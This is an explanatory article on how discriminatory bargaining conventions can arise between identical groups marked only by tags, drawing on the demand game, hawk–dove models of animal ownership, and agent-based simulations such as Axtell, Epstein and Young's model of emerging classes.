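# How unequal and discriminatory conventions emerge between social categories

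## What is an unequal convention, and how is its emergence modelled?

An unequal convention is a settled way of dividing something, such as money, work or credit, that regularly gives members of one social group more than members of another. Each person has reason to follow it as long as everyone else does. Philosophers and economists study such conventions with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, and with computer simulations of many simple agents. They want to know whether such a convention can arise between two groups that differ only in a visible mark.

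The division of housework in the United States may be an unequal convention. Men average about 8 hours of housework a week and women about 20, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Is Housework Holding Back Wage Equality*. It might make sense for the partner who earns less to do more of the chores, and in same-sex couples the lower earner does. But in dual-earner couples of a man and a woman, the man does about the same amount whether he earns 20 percent of the household's income or 80 percent. *Winning the Bread and Baking it Too* (Hancock, Lafortune and Low, 2025) used a model of the household to test one common explanation, that women have a large comparative advantage in housework. Such an advantage could account for some of the facts about how couples divide chores, but not for why men's hours respond so little to relative wages. The model matched that pattern only when the economists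 added a cost tied to gender itself, which Low attributes to gender norms. She infers this partly by elimination, and the figures don't show how such a norm began, which models of emergence try to explain.

### Conventions, and conventions that discriminate

The standard philosophical account of convention comes from David Lewis, who in 1969 described a convention as an arbitrary, self-perpetuating solution to a coordination problem, a situation in which people benefit from coordinating their actions and can do so in more than one way. Driving on the right is the stock example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) lists Lewis's five conditions for a regularity in behaviour to be a convention. First, everyone conforms to it. Second, everyone expects everyone else to conform. Third, everyone has roughly the same preferences over the possible combinations of actions.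 Fourth, everyone prefers that all conform, provided that at least all but one do. Fifth, there is an alternative regularity that everyone would prefer all to follow if at least all but one followed it. This last condition captures the arbitrariness of conventions, since it excludes any regularity without a workable alternative. All five conditions must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows they hold, knows that the others know it, and so on.

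Lewis had in mind people whose interests largely coincide. When people divide a resource, their interests partly conflict because each would prefer the larger share. Robert Sugden and Peter Vanderschraaf, among others, have widened Lewis's definition to cover such cases, mainly by dropping the fourth condition. A looser definition is enough for work on inequality, where a convention is a pattern of behaviour that each person follows because the others do, and another pattern could have worked instead.

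A discriminatory convention gives people different shares according to their group. *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model* (Axtell, Epstein and Young, 2000), an early simulation of how classes form, gives three examples: inheritance by the eldest son, the custom in the American South that Black passengers sat at the back of the bus, and lower pay for women or Black workers who do the same job as others. (The bus is an impure case, since law and police enforced the custom.) The paper calls these conventions discriminatory "norms", using the word to mean only a state that perpetuates itself. Other writers reserve it for conventions that have also acquired moral force, so that people who break them face disapproval as well as a worse bargain.

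A discriminatory convention requires neither prejudice nor differences in skill, which are the more usual explanations of unequal treatment. Economists call discrimination taste-based when it is caused by dislike, and statistical when people treat group membership as a clue to ability. Under a discriminatory convention, people who expect every member of the other group to hold out for the larger share lose by asking for half, while those who expect the other group to give way lose by asking for less than the larger share. People on both sides may think the arrangement unjust and know that the other side is just as able.

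*The Origins of Unfairness* (2019), by Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher of science at the University of California, Irvine, is the fullest account of this approach. She does not present conventions as a replacement for the older explanations. In a 2021 interview about the book, also titled *The Origins of Unfairness*, she told the UCI School of Social Sciences that unfair conventions can emerge without gender or racial bias, but that such biases play an important part in real inequity.

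### The demand game

Most of the models use a game that derives from John Nash's 1950 work on bargaining. Two players each claim a share of a resource. If the claims add up to no more than the whole, both players get what they claimed. Otherwise, bargaining fails and each player gets a fallback payoff, called the disagreement point, which is nothing in the simplest version. O'Connor (2022), in *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair*, lists international trade agreements, sharecropping contracts and the division of household labour among the cases modelled this way. In all of these, many divisions are possible, the parties rank them differently, and everyone ends up worse off if both sides are too aggressive.

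If players can claim any amount from 0 to 100, the game has infinitely many stable outcomes, because every pair of claims that adds up to exactly 100 is stable. Modellers therefore usually allow only three claims. Axtell and colleagues use Low (30), Medium (50) and High (70). O'Connor uses 3, 5 and 7 out of 10, which is the same game on a smaller scale. In each cell of the table below, the first number goes to the row player and the second to the column player.

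| | Low (30) | Medium (50) | High (70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low (30)** | 30, 30 | 30, 50 | **30, 70** |
| **Medium (50)** | 50, 30 | **50, 50** | 0, 0 |
| **High (70)** | **70, 30** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The three cells in bold are the game's pure Nash equilibria. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing their choice alone, and "pure" means that each player makes one definite claim instead of leaving it to chance. When both players claim Medium, a player who switches to High pushes the total to 120 and gets nothing, and a player who switches to Low gets 30 instead of 50. When one player claims Low and the other claims High, the Low player would also push the total to 120 and get nothing by switching to Medium, and the High player would get less than 70 by claiming less. Low against Medium is not an equilibrium, because it leaves 20 unclaimed and either player could get more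 by claiming more.

So one equilibrium is equal and two are unequal, and the unequal two differ only in which party gets the larger share. All three divide the full 100. Once two parties have settled on 30 and 70, there is no unclaimed amount that might give them a shared reason to move to 50 and 50, and the disadvantaged party cannot make that change alone.

### Tags

If everyone in a population looks alike, a split of 30 and 70 cannot serve as a general rule, because two strangers have no way to know which of them should claim High. If both claim High, they get nothing, and if both claim Low, they leave 40 unclaimed. Medium against Medium is the only equilibrium that everyone can play with everyone else.

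A tag is a visible mark of group membership that has no effect on payoffs. In the abstract version it is a green or yellow badge, and in the applications it is a social category such as gender or race. In *Dynamics of Inequity*, O'Connor (2025) describes social categories as those that a society widely recognises and that its members use to guide their behaviour towards others. She writes that gender and age always play this role, and that race, class, caste and religion commonly do. Agents condition on tags when they choose an action according to their partner's group. O'Connor writes such a strategy as a pair, with the claim against one's own group first and the claim against the other group second. For example, a green agent with the strategy ⟨Medium, Low⟩ claims 50 from other greens and 30 from yellows. With three possible claims against each group, there are nine strategies.

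One population can then hold different rules for insiders and outsiders, because agents learn each rule from different experience. In the simulation by Axtell and colleagues, each agent remembers the tag and claim of every recent opponent. When it meets a yellow, it consults only its memories of yellows, so greens can split evenly among themselves while giving way to every yellow they meet. The tag can help decide who should claim High whenever the partners come from different groups, but not within a group, where both have the same tag.

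In a discriminatory convention, members of one group claim High against members of another, who claim Low in return, and each claim is the best response to the other.

In their review of *The Origins of Unfairness*, Watkins and Smead point out that the models partly assume the ability to tell the groups apart. In the basic models, agents start out divided into categories, and conditional behaviour then emerges.

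### How behaviour changes

An equilibrium is a state in which a population can remain. To explain how the population reaches it, a modeller needs a rule for how agents revise their behaviour. Most work on this subject uses one of two such rules.

Axtell and colleagues use best reply to a remembered sample, a rule that Young had developed earlier. Agents meet in random pairs. Each remembers the claims of its last *m* opponents and assumes that the next opponent will claim Low, Medium or High with the same frequencies. It then makes the claim with the highest average payoff against those frequencies. Suppose that a green agent remembers ten yellow opponents, of whom five claimed High, four Medium and one Low. Low always earns 30. Medium succeeds half the time, so it earns 25 on average, and High succeeds one time in ten, so it earns 7. The agent therefore claims Low. If three of the ten had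 claimed High, six Medium and one Low, Medium would have earned 35 on average, and the agent would have claimed Medium. With these payoffs, Medium is better than Low only while fewer than 40 percent of the remembered opponents claimed High.

With a small probability ε, an agent also ignores its memory and picks one of the three claims at random. On average, one random pick in three is the best reply anyway, so an ε of 0.2 produces an actual error about 13 percent of the time. These random picks represent experimentation, imitation or error. Without them, a population that reached a convention would never leave it.

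The agents are rational only in a limited sense. An agent that remembers ten encounters may have met unrepresentative opponents, so its beliefs about the other group can be quite wrong. It treats its opponents' habits as fixed, although they are learning too. It also never accepts a loss now to teach others to expect something different, so no green agent in the model holds out for 50 on principle or as part of a campaign.

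The second rule, replicator dynamics, tracks the population and leaves individuals out. Biologists devised it for natural selection, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) notes that "evolution" in this field often means cultural change in beliefs and norms. For each action *i*, let *x*ᵢ be the share of the population that uses it, *f*ᵢ its average payoff, and φ the average payoff across the whole population. Then:

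d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ (*f*ᵢ − φ)

An action spreads at a rate proportional to how common it already is multiplied by how far its payoff exceeds the average, and it declines if it earns less than the average. The usual interpretation is that people imitate those who are doing well.

In a single population with the proportions from a worked example in O'Connor's lecture, 20 percent claim Low, 50 percent Medium and 30 percent High. With the payoffs in the table above, Low earns an average of 30, Medium 35 (it succeeds against 70 percent of partners) and High 14, and the population average is 27.7. O'Connor's book uses a version of the rule that moves in steps. As Watkins and Smead state it, an action's new frequency is its old frequency times its payoff, divided by the average payoff. After one step, Low rises from 20 percent to about 22, Medium rises from 50 to about 63, and High falls from 30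 to about 15. High declines because it succeeds only against Low claimers, and there are too few of them.

With two groups, greens and yellows, each group has its own shares of members claiming Low, Medium and High. A green's payoff from a claim against yellows depends on what the yellows are claiming, and vice versa, so a change in one group's claims changes the other group's payoffs. But players copy only members of their own group, so a claim spreads within a group when it earns more than that group's average.

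Young has doubted whether replicator dynamics suits human beings, who act on beliefs and desires rather than inherited programs. Its defenders respond by deriving the equation from plausible accounts of imitation or of learning from reward. Replicator dynamics also differs from noisy best reply in having no element of chance, so the starting mix of actions determines the outcome, and an action that nobody uses never appears. Under noisy best reply, chance can lead two populations that start out alike to different conventions.

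The convention a population reaches can depend on its starting mix, and the set of starting points that lead to a given convention is called its basin of attraction. In a driving game where only being on the same side as the other car matters, keeping right earns more than the average whenever more than half keep right, so it spreads until everyone does it. The boundary between basins is harder to find in the demand game with two groups, where a starting point consists of the shares of all three claims on each side. Modellers therefore usually run the equations from many random starts and count how often each convention results. A convention with a large basin is in that sense easy to reach. However, the count treats every starting mix as equally likely, while an actual society starts from the mix its history has produced.

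### Why the agents are identical

In the basic models, greens and yellows have the same payoffs, memory and way of learning, and neither group can coerce the other. Real groups differ in wealth, numbers, legal standing and much else, but modellers make the groups identical to isolate the effect of bargaining. If a modeller gave the yellows more skill, or a dislike of greens, and the yellows then came away with 70, nobody could tell how much of the gap was due to the skill or dislike and how much to the bargaining. When the agents are identical, any lasting inequality must come from the claims they happened to start with, the partners they happened to meet, and what they learned from them.

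O'Connor reduces the model to social categories, behaviour that depends on them, and learning. If these three can produce a discriminatory convention, then one can emerge without differences in ability or prejudice. This is a claim about what is possible, and a largely favourable review of *The Origins of Unfairness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews classes the book's arguments as "how possibly" explanations, whose force depends on how well the games match people's actual interactions.

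## Why can an arbitrary label settle a contest between equals?

In the 1970s, biologists worked out how a mark with no effect on payoffs can settle a conflict. They wanted to explain why animals competing for territory or mates so often avoid a serious fight. Their main tool was the hawk–dove game, which grew out of a 1973 paper by John Maynard Smith and George Price. *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976) describes a simple version in which two animals want the same thing. A hawk escalates until its opponent retreats or one of them is injured. A dove only displays, and retreats if the other escalates. A hawk therefore always beats a dove, and two doves each have an even chance of winning.

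Suppose the prize is worth 4 and an injury is worth −8. Two hawks each have an even chance of winning 4 or losing 8, which averages −2. The row player's payoff again comes first.

| | Hawk | Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −2, −2 | 4, 0 |
| **Dove** | 0, 4 | 2, 2 |

A population of doves would average 2 each, but it can't last, because a single hawk among them would get 4 every time. A population of hawks can't last either, because a single dove would get 0 while the hawks averaged −2. If a share *p* of the population plays hawk, a hawk earns 4 − 6*p* on average and a dove earns 2 − 2*p*. The two are equal when *p* is one half, and everyone then averages 1. In general, the share of hawks equals the value of the prize divided by the loss from an injury, as long as the loss is larger. A quarter of all contests are between two hawks, and their injuries explain why the average is 1 instead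 of the 2 that a population of doves would get.

Maynard Smith and his colleagues called a strategy evolutionarily stable if, once everyone uses it, no rare alternative can do better. More exactly, strategy *I* is stable if every alternative *J* either earns less against *I* than *I* does, or earns the same against *I* but less against *J* than *I* does. Playing hawk half the time is stable by this definition. The hawk–dove game thus has no stable equal division. In the demand game, by contrast, two players who both claim Medium have no reason to change.

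### Letting the label decide

Now suppose that in every contest one animal, the owner, arrived before the other, the intruder, and that both know which is which. Being the owner doesn't make an animal stronger or change what the prize is worth to it. But an animal's strategy can now depend on its role. In the strategy biologists call bourgeois, an animal fights if it is the owner and yields if it is the intruder. The table shows what a single animal would earn in a population where all the others follow the bourgeois strategy.

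| Strategy of the single animal | As owner | As intruder | Average if the roles are equally common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight as owner, yield as intruder | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Always hawk | 4 | −2 | 1 |
| Always dove | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Yield as owner, fight as intruder | 2 | −2 | 0 |

Following the rule earns 2, and every departure from it earns less. The population avoids all fights, as a population of doves would, but hawks can't exploit it. The rule can also displace the old half-and-half mix. Against opponents who play hawk half the time, every strategy earns 1, so the first few animals to follow the rule lose nothing. When they meet each other they earn 2, so the rule spreads.

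The argument does not depend on what "owner" means. If the owner yields and the intruder fights, the columns of the table swap places and the average is still 2, so the opposite rule is just as stable. Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell (2006) pointed out in *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior* that a rule by which the animal facing the sun gives way would also work. The label works like a traffic light, which tells one driver to go and the other to stop. Each driver does best to obey it as long as the other does. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium. *Strict and Symmetric Correlated Equilibria Are the Distributions of the ESS's* proves that the stable outcomes of animal conflicts with roles that don't affect payoffs are the symmetric correlated equilibria in which disobeying the signal makes a player strictly worse off.

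The economist Reinhard Selten proved a more general result in *A Note on Evolutionarily Stable Strategies in Asymmetric Animal Conflicts* (1980, reprinted 1988). If two opponents always have different roles, an evolutionarily stable strategy must be pure, meaning that it prescribes one action for each role, such as fighting or yielding, rather than a mixture of the two.

Geritz (2011), in *Evolution and the Theory of Games*, gives a short proof based on who meets whom. In the unlabelled population, the half-and-half mix corrects itself because animals that play hawk too often meet one another and get hurt. In a population where owners and intruders each play hawk half the time, a few animals that always fight as intruders but otherwise behave like the rest do just as well as the others. Intruders never meet other intruders, so in that role these animals don't face one another's extra aggression,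 and nothing pushes the mix back to one half. Once intruders fight more than half the time, owners do better to yield, which makes fighting even more advantageous for intruders, and the population moves to the rule that intruders win. A small drift the other way leads to the rule that owners win.

### Roles that rotate and labels that stay fixed

The average of 2 depends on each animal being the owner about as often as the intruder. Every animal then gains from the rule, because it loses less by giving up some contests than it would in the fights it avoids. Maynard Smith and Parker built this condition into their analysis by assuming that the genes for a strategy are independent of those that affect an animal's role.

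If the role is a fixed mark of group membership, the two columns of the table apply to different individuals. If greens fight and yellows yield whenever a green meets a yellow, a green gets 4 each time and a yellow gets 0. The average across both groups is still 2, up from 1 without labels, but the yellows' own average has fallen from 1 to 0.

A yellow still can't gain by fighting. The greens she meets will all fight, so she averages −2 if she fights and 0 if she yields. She can't get back to her average from before the labels by ignoring them, either. If she fights half the time, as everyone did then, she averages −1, because her opponents no longer yield half the time. Greens would do better to yield only if more than half of the yellows they met fought back, and until then each yellow who fights does worse than one who yields. Imitation within the group doesn't help, since the most successful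 yellows are those who yield.

Maynard Smith and Parker briefly noted that animals might settle contests by a fixed physical feature unrelated to fighting ability, such as skin colour. Animals with the helpful feature would then usually have the favoured role, and natural selection would spread the feature. In *This Week's Citation Classic* (1989), Maynard Smith suggested that differences in the brightness of birds' plumage may have evolved because they provide a conventional cue. The descendants of losing animals may therefore eventually acquire the winning mark, whereas people can't usually acquire another race or caste in this way.

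A group label also differs from ownership in that two people with the same label can meet. Selten's condition that opponents always have different roles then fails in some encounters. When two greens meet, they play the unlabelled game, where the mix of hawk and dove is stable. Kôno (2011), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies Based on Bayesian Games*, worked out all the equilibria and stable strategies of a hawk–dove game in which animals with the same role may meet.

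Yielding is better than fighting only if an injury would do the loser more harm than the prize would do it good. The biologist Alan Grafen argued in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests* (1987) that the convention itself can make this condition fail. The harm from losing a fight is the difference between the loser's prospects afterwards and the prospects it would have had if it had retreated. Suppose that animals can breed only on a territory, that territories last a long time, and that vacant ones are rare. If everyone respects ownership, an animal without a territory will almost never breed. It has little to lose even by dying, so it should fight. Grafen called this the desperado effect.

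He applied it to every asymmetry he called divisive, meaning one that condemns some individuals to lose for life. Adult size is divisive if only the winners of fights breed, because the smallest adult will never win under a rule that favours size. Age is not divisive if the old win, because a young animal that avoids injury will one day be old. A rule that favoured the young would fail, because the old would have no future wins to wait for.

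A fixed group label is divisive in Grafen's sense, so his argument counts against a convention that leaves one group with nothing to lose, but much less against one that leaves it a smaller share. In the demand game, the group that claims Low still has 30 to lose. Yellows receive 0 in the hawk–dove game, so whether they would keep yielding depends on what else they have.

### Do animals let the owner win?

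Some early experiments fitted the theory well. Maynard Smith and Parker described Gilbert's experiment on a Californian swallowtail butterfly, whose males occupy hilltops where females come to mate. A male arriving at an occupied hilltop normally retreats without a long contest. Gilbert let two males occupy the same hilltop on alternate days, keeping each in darkness on the days between. After two weeks he released both on the same day, and they fought a prolonged and damaging contest. We would expect this if prior occupation is the cue, because both males had reason to act as owner.

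They also cited Hans Kummer's work with hamadryas baboons. Kummer left a male with an unfamiliar female for 15 minutes while a second male watched. When let in, the second male avoided a conflict and left the pair alone. Kummer later repeated the test with another female and swapped the males' roles, and again the first arrival kept her. Since each male gave way in turn, a lasting difference in strength can't explain both results, although the male who arrived first may have valued the female more after his efforts to bond with her.

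The best-known case is the speckled wood butterfly, whose males defend patches of sunlight on the woodland floor. Nick Davies reported in 1978 that the resident always won. His study became key evidence for the idea that ownership works as an arbitrary cue, though he told Sridhar (2018), in *Revisiting Davies 1978*, that he had not set out to test the theory. But Kemp and Wiklund (2004), in *Residency effects in animal contests*, later concluded that residency is not an arbitrary cue in this species. Their experiments supported the explanation that more aggressive males accumulate as residents. In an experiment by Bergman, Olofsson and Wiklund, summarised by A Bug Blog (2011), time spent in a sunspot made a male more persistent and more likely to win, even if he had previously been the subordinate male.

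The general objection is that owners tend to differ from intruders in ways that affect who wins. Strong animals win territories and keep them, a basking butterfly may warm up and fly better, and a territory can become more valuable to an owner who has spent time there. Where such differences exist, biologists don't need a convention to explain why owners win.

A label that correlates with strength can still work as a convention. Maynard Smith and Parker did not deny differences in strength, but showed that contests could be settled without them. A convention can even run against strength. With a prize of 4 and an injury cost of 8, Geritz's formula implies that a rule by which the stronger animal yields to the weaker is stable if the stronger would win fewer than two-thirds of their fights, because its advantage is then too small to justify the risk of injury. Maynard Smith and Parker called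 such rules paradoxical and thought them unlikely in nature, partly because they are harder for a population to reach. In one of their models, a rule favouring the side with less to gain was stable once established, but could not evolve from a population that ignored the difference.

Records of fights are also a poor guide to whether animals respect ownership. If intruders normally leave at once, there is no fight to record. Kokko and colleagues cite a study of cichlid fish that excluded the 95 percent of encounters in which the intruder simply retreated. But counting every retreat as respect for ownership could overstate it, because, as Grafen noted, an animal that leaves may only have been checking whether the territory was free.

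The rarity of the reversed rule is the harder problem for a theory of pure convention. The simple model makes this rule as stable as the bourgeois rule, yet Kokko and colleagues knew of only two species reported to follow it. One is the goldeye, a fish observed in captivity, and the other is a social spider, *Oecobius civitas*. A spider driven from its hole runs into a neighbour's web and the neighbour leaves for another web, so one intrusion sets off a chain of moves.

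Kokko and colleagues explained why owners might win even when they are no stronger than their challengers. In their model, the numbers of owners and homeless animals depend on how often animals fight. When more homeless animals die fighting, the survivors face less competition for vacant territories, so waiting for one becomes a better choice. Owners have no similar reason to give way, since a territory with fewer challengers is worth more. The biologists simulated 1,000 populations, each with randomly chosen death rates, injury risks and encounter rates, and each starting with every animal always fighting. Full or partial respect for owners evolved in 592 of them, 398 stayed in constant conflict, and 10 reached the reversed rule, in which owners give way. So one role can be more likely than its opposite to become the winning one, even if it has no bearing on strength or the value of the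 prize.

### Property without law

The economist Robert Sugden applied this reasoning to human property. In *Spontaneous Order* (1989), he describes a fishing village on the Yorkshire coast where, by an unwritten rule, the first person onto a stretch of shore after high tide could gather the driftwood left by a storm. In *Property* (2005), a chapter of his book on rights and cooperation, he discusses David Hume's claim that property law is at root a convention, which grew slowly as people experienced the inconvenience of breaking it. Sugden asks whether self-enforcing property rules could evolve without any legal system among people concerned only with their own interests.

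The bourgeois strategy suggests how an arbitrary label could settle a contest between equals. If possessors defend what they have and others expect them to, a would-be taker does better to leave it alone. *Possession is nine tenths of the law* (2021) uses this reasoning to link Sugden's account to the biologists' model. However, the reversed rule, under which possessors give way to takers, works equally well in theory, so the basic game doesn't explain why so many societies respect possession. This difficulty prompted the laboratory experiment in *Being Bourgeois. the Emergence of Private Property in the Lab*.

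The driftwood rule is also much closer to a rotating role than to a group label. Each storm brings more wood, so a villager who finds the shore taken one day can get up earlier the next time. A rule that reserved the wood for certain families could prevent just as many fights, and nobody outside those families could gain by breaking it alone. Land ownership can come to resemble such a rule even if it began with first possession, because owners usually keep their land, and people born after all the land is taken may never have a chance to be first.

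## How do tags turn identical bargainers into classes?

Unlike the hawk–dove game, the demand game has a stable equal division, so a label can produce classes there only if learning leads people away from that division. Axtell and colleagues built their simulation to test whether this could happen in a population that starts without norms or classes.

Most of Axtell and colleagues' runs have 100 agents. In each period the computer draws 50 random pairs, so an agent bargains about once per period. The agents follow the noisy best-reply rule described earlier, in which ε is the probability that an agent picks its claim at random. In the runs they illustrate, ε is 0.2, and agents remember 10 claims in the version without tags and 20 in the version with tags.

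### The best reply to a remembered sample

Let *L*, *M* and *H* be the shares of Low, Medium and High among the claims an agent remembers, which add up to 1. Low always earns 30. Medium fails only against High, so it averages 50(*L* + *M*). High succeeds only against Low, so it averages 70*L*. Comparing these payoffs in pairs gives three thresholds.

| Comparison | Payoffs | Condition |
|---|---|---|
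| High is better than Low | 70*L* > 30 | *L* is more than 3/7, or about 43 percent |
| High is better than Medium | 70*L* > 50(*L* + *M*) | *L* is more than 2.5 times *M* |
| Medium is better than Low | 50(*L* + *M*) > 30 | *L* and *M* together are more than 3/5 |

Poza, Villafáñez and Pajares, in *Impact of tag recognition in economic decisions*, describe an agent who remembers opponents claiming Low three times, Medium once and High once. Low would earn the agent 30 on average, Medium 40 and High 42, so it claims High. All three would earn 30 if the remembered claims were about 43 percent Low, 17 percent Medium and 40 percent High. Near that point, one or two encounters can change an agent's best reply.

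An agent that remembers no Medium claims will never find Medium the best reply. If it remembers any Lows, High earns more than Medium, and if it remembers only Highs, Low does. A population can therefore stop compromising and return to it only through random picks. An agent whose memory contains the three claims in equal numbers will claim Medium, which then earns about 33, against 30 for Low and 23 for High. A population that starts with random memories thus leans slightly towards equality.

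### Without tags

In one run, Axtell and colleagues started the agents with memories scattered around the point where the three claims earn the same. After 80 periods, nearly all agents had faced mostly Medium claims and were claiming Medium themselves.

Another start led within 150 periods to a "fractious" state, in which almost everyone claims either High or Low, much like the mixed population of hawks and doves. If nobody claims Medium, High and Low both earn an average of 30 when 3/7 of claims are Low. In this run the average was lower, at about a quarter of the resource, or half of what the equal norm yields. Some of the loss comes from pairs who both claim High and get nothing, and the rest from pairs who both claim Low and leave 40 unclaimed. The state lasted for more than a billion periods, but it did not produce classes because agents kept switching between the two claims as their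 memories changed.

### With two tags

Axtell and colleagues then divided the 100 agents into two groups of 50, identical except for their tags, and let each agent remember the two groups' claims separately.

Suppose that a yellow remembers ten greens, of whom five claimed High, three Medium and two Low. Greens as a whole may be no more aggressive than anyone else, and she may just have met an unusual sample. But given these memories, she can expect to earn 30 from Low, 25 from Medium and 14 from High, so she claims Low against the next green. Suppose that he now remembers four Lows, including hers, three Mediums and three Highs, which makes Medium his best reply. If two more yellows claim Low against him, and these memories replace one Medium and one High, he remembers six Lows, two Mediums and two Highs. He can now expect 42 from High and 40 from Medium, so he claims High against every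 yellow he meets. Some of those yellows had expected a compromise, and his claims add Highs to their memories too.

If enough agents on both sides go through this, their mistaken beliefs become true. Nearly all greens claim High against yellows, and nearly all yellows claim Low. With ε at 0.2, about 87 percent of claims follow the rule, and the other two claims make up about 7 percent each. A yellow then does best by claiming Low, which earns 30, compared with an average of about 7 from Medium and 5 from High. A green does best by claiming High, which earns about 61 on average, compared with 47 from Medium and 30 from Low.

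Four runs by Axtell and colleagues, which differed in their starting memories, ended in four different arrangements.

| Periods | Among greens | Among yellows | Between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | Equal | Equal | Equal |
| 150 | Equal | Fractious | Equal |
| 225 | Equal | Equal | Greens claim High, yellows Low |
| 260 | Equal | Fractious | Greens claim High, yellows Low |

The paper's payoffs for the third arrangement, 70 for the favoured group and 30 for the other, apply only to meetings between the groups. About half of an agent's meetings are with its own group, where everyone gets 50. Leaving random picks aside, greens, the favoured group, therefore average 60 (half of 50 plus half of 70), and yellows average 40 (half of 50 plus half of 30). The population average is 50, the same as under full equality, so the class system does not reduce the total payoff. Moving to equal shares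 would lower each green's average by 10 and raise each yellow's by 10.

Axtell and colleagues found the fourth arrangement the most interesting and the most disturbing, because a united elite faces a divided underclass even though every agent is making its best reply. Yellows get 30 from greens and, at the hawk–dove mix worked out above, about 30 from one another, so they average about 30, while greens average 60. This time resources are wasted, and the yellows bear all of the loss.

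### How long do classes last?

Because bargainers sometimes pick at random, no arrangement is permanent. Axtell and colleagues state that the equal norm, both within and between groups, is the only stochastically stable one. In the long run, the population spends nearly all of its time at or near equality as ε becomes very small. This result requires memories to be long enough and the population to be large enough relative to memory length.

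The thresholds above may explain why equality has this advantage. When agents remember 20 claims, an agent under the equal norm remembers Mediums and would do better to claim Low only if at least nine of the 20 were random Highs. A green under the discriminatory norm remembers Lows and would do better to settle for Medium once six of the 20 were random Mediums. Each particular wrong claim has a probability of ε/3. As ε shrinks, nine such claims become far rarer than six, so the population leaves the equal norm far less often than the discriminatory one.

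But six coincidences are already unlikely, and the number needed grows in proportion to memory, so the chance of getting them falls exponentially. If ε is 0.2 and yellows depart from Low only through random picks, about 1 green in 40 has a memory misleading enough to make her give up High when memories hold ten claims, and about 1 in 470 when they hold 20. One misled green makes little difference, since a yellow keeps claiming Low until under 40 percent of the greens she remembers claimed High, or over 3/7 claimed Low. Many greens have to be misled over the same period, which is less likely the more greens there are.

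Axtell and colleagues measured waiting times of this kind only in the version without tags, starting from the fractious state. The average time to reach equality grew exponentially with both memory and population. With ten agents and ε at 0.1, it passed 100,000 periods when agents remembered 13 claims and reached about a million when they remembered 18. Poza, Villafáñez and colleagues independently reprogrammed the model in *New insights on the Emergence of Classes Model* and found the same pattern.

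The researchers could not produce similar figures for classes because moves from a class system to equality were too rare to study. This was true even with ten agents in each group, a memory of ten and ε at 0.1, which should have made escape fairly easy. In the version without tags, about 1,000 periods had been enough in some settings. The evidence that class systems last longer than fractious states is that too few ended for the researchers to estimate a duration. The paper's introduction nevertheless describes the measured times as exits from discriminatory regimes, and the survey *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) repeats this.

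Classes can outlast any real society even though the equal norm is the stable one in the long run. A million periods means about a million bargains per agent, more than any person could complete. If the chance of a transition is one in a million per period, the chance that one occurs within 1,000 periods is about 0.1 percent. Physicists call this broken ergodicity, meaning that a system could in principle visit all its possible states but stays in one region for as long as anyone could watch.

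These waiting times depend on two assumptions that slow escape. Agents meet at random across the whole population, whereas if they met their neighbours instead, a change could start with a few people. Agents also never coordinate their departures from the rule.

### How easily do classes form?

How long a class system lasts matters only if a population develops one in the first place, and Axtell and colleagues show single runs without saying how often each outcome occurred. When Poza and colleagues used the original settings of 100 agents and a memory of 20, classes never appeared. They contacted Axtell to check that they had the same decision rule. To get classes under that rule, they had to reduce the population to ten agents per group, the memory to five claims and ε to 0.05, and even then nearly all runs ended in equality.

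Sample size probably explains much of this. If memories start out random, about a third of the remembered claims are High, and giving way is generally the yellows' best reply only when Highs exceed 40 percent of the claims they remember as a group. Ten yellows with five memories each hold only 50 claims, so their share of Highs typically differs from a third by about 7 percentage points. Fifty yellows with 20 memories each hold 1,000 claims, and the typical difference is 1.5 points. A share above 40 percent therefore occurs by luck quite often in the small group but is extremely unlikely in the large one.

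The starting point may also explain why the two sets of results differ. In their first run without tags, Axtell and colleagues scattered the agents' initial memories around the point where all three claims earn the same, while Poza and colleagues filled them with random claims. If the runs with tags also started near the point of equal earnings, small chance events could have decided which outcome they reached.

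Poza and colleagues found that classes formed much more often when agents used a cruder rule. Each agent makes the best reply to the claim it remembers most often, however narrow the majority, so it answers High with Low, Medium with Medium, and Low with High. With random memories, about two-thirds of agents then start by claiming High or Low, so the original rule's slight lean towards Medium disappears. The model's success therefore depends on whether people respond to the whole range of what they have met or to what seems typical. Poza and colleagues think the cruder rule is more realistic, but they did not test it on people.

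The physicist Gérard Weisbuch (2018), in *Persistence of discrimination*, changed both memory and choice. His agents don't remember what their opponents claimed. Each agent keeps a score *J* for each of the three claims, based on what that claim has earned it. After every bargain all three scores shrink by a fraction γ, and the agent adds what it has just earned to the score of the claim it made. It then chooses claim *j* with probability

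*P*ⱼ = exp(β*J*ⱼ) / Σ exp(β*J*)

where the sum runs over all three claims. If β is close to zero, the agent chooses almost at random, and if β is large, it nearly always makes the claim with the highest score. Unlike the constant ε, this rule makes agents experiment less as their experience becomes more clear-cut.

Weisbuch also found a regime in which one group claims High and the other Low, in simulations with two tagged groups of 100 agents, β = 2 and γ = 0.05. This regime is a stable end state in his model, whereas random choices would eventually break it up in the original. But the simulations reached it only if one group leaned towards High at the start. Weisbuch concludes that learning from bargaining can strengthen and preserve discrimination but does not create it, and he notes that wars and invasions have often left long-lasting discrimination behind.

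The stability Weisbuch found depends a good deal on his choice rule. A yellow agent who always claims Low and gets 0.3 of the resource ends up with a score of 0.3/0.05, or 6, for that claim and close to 0 for the others. She then has about a 1 in 80,000 chance of trying anything else. Under the original rule with ε at 0.2, that chance would be about 13 percent. Weisbuch's agents can even get stuck in a state without tags where everyone claims Low and 40 percent of the resource goes unclaimed. This isn't an equilibrium of the demand game, since anyone who switched to High would get 70 percent of it, but the agents almost never try it. On the other hand, he searched for the original model's fractious state and never found it, and he suspects that the original model's constant rate of random choice had produced it.

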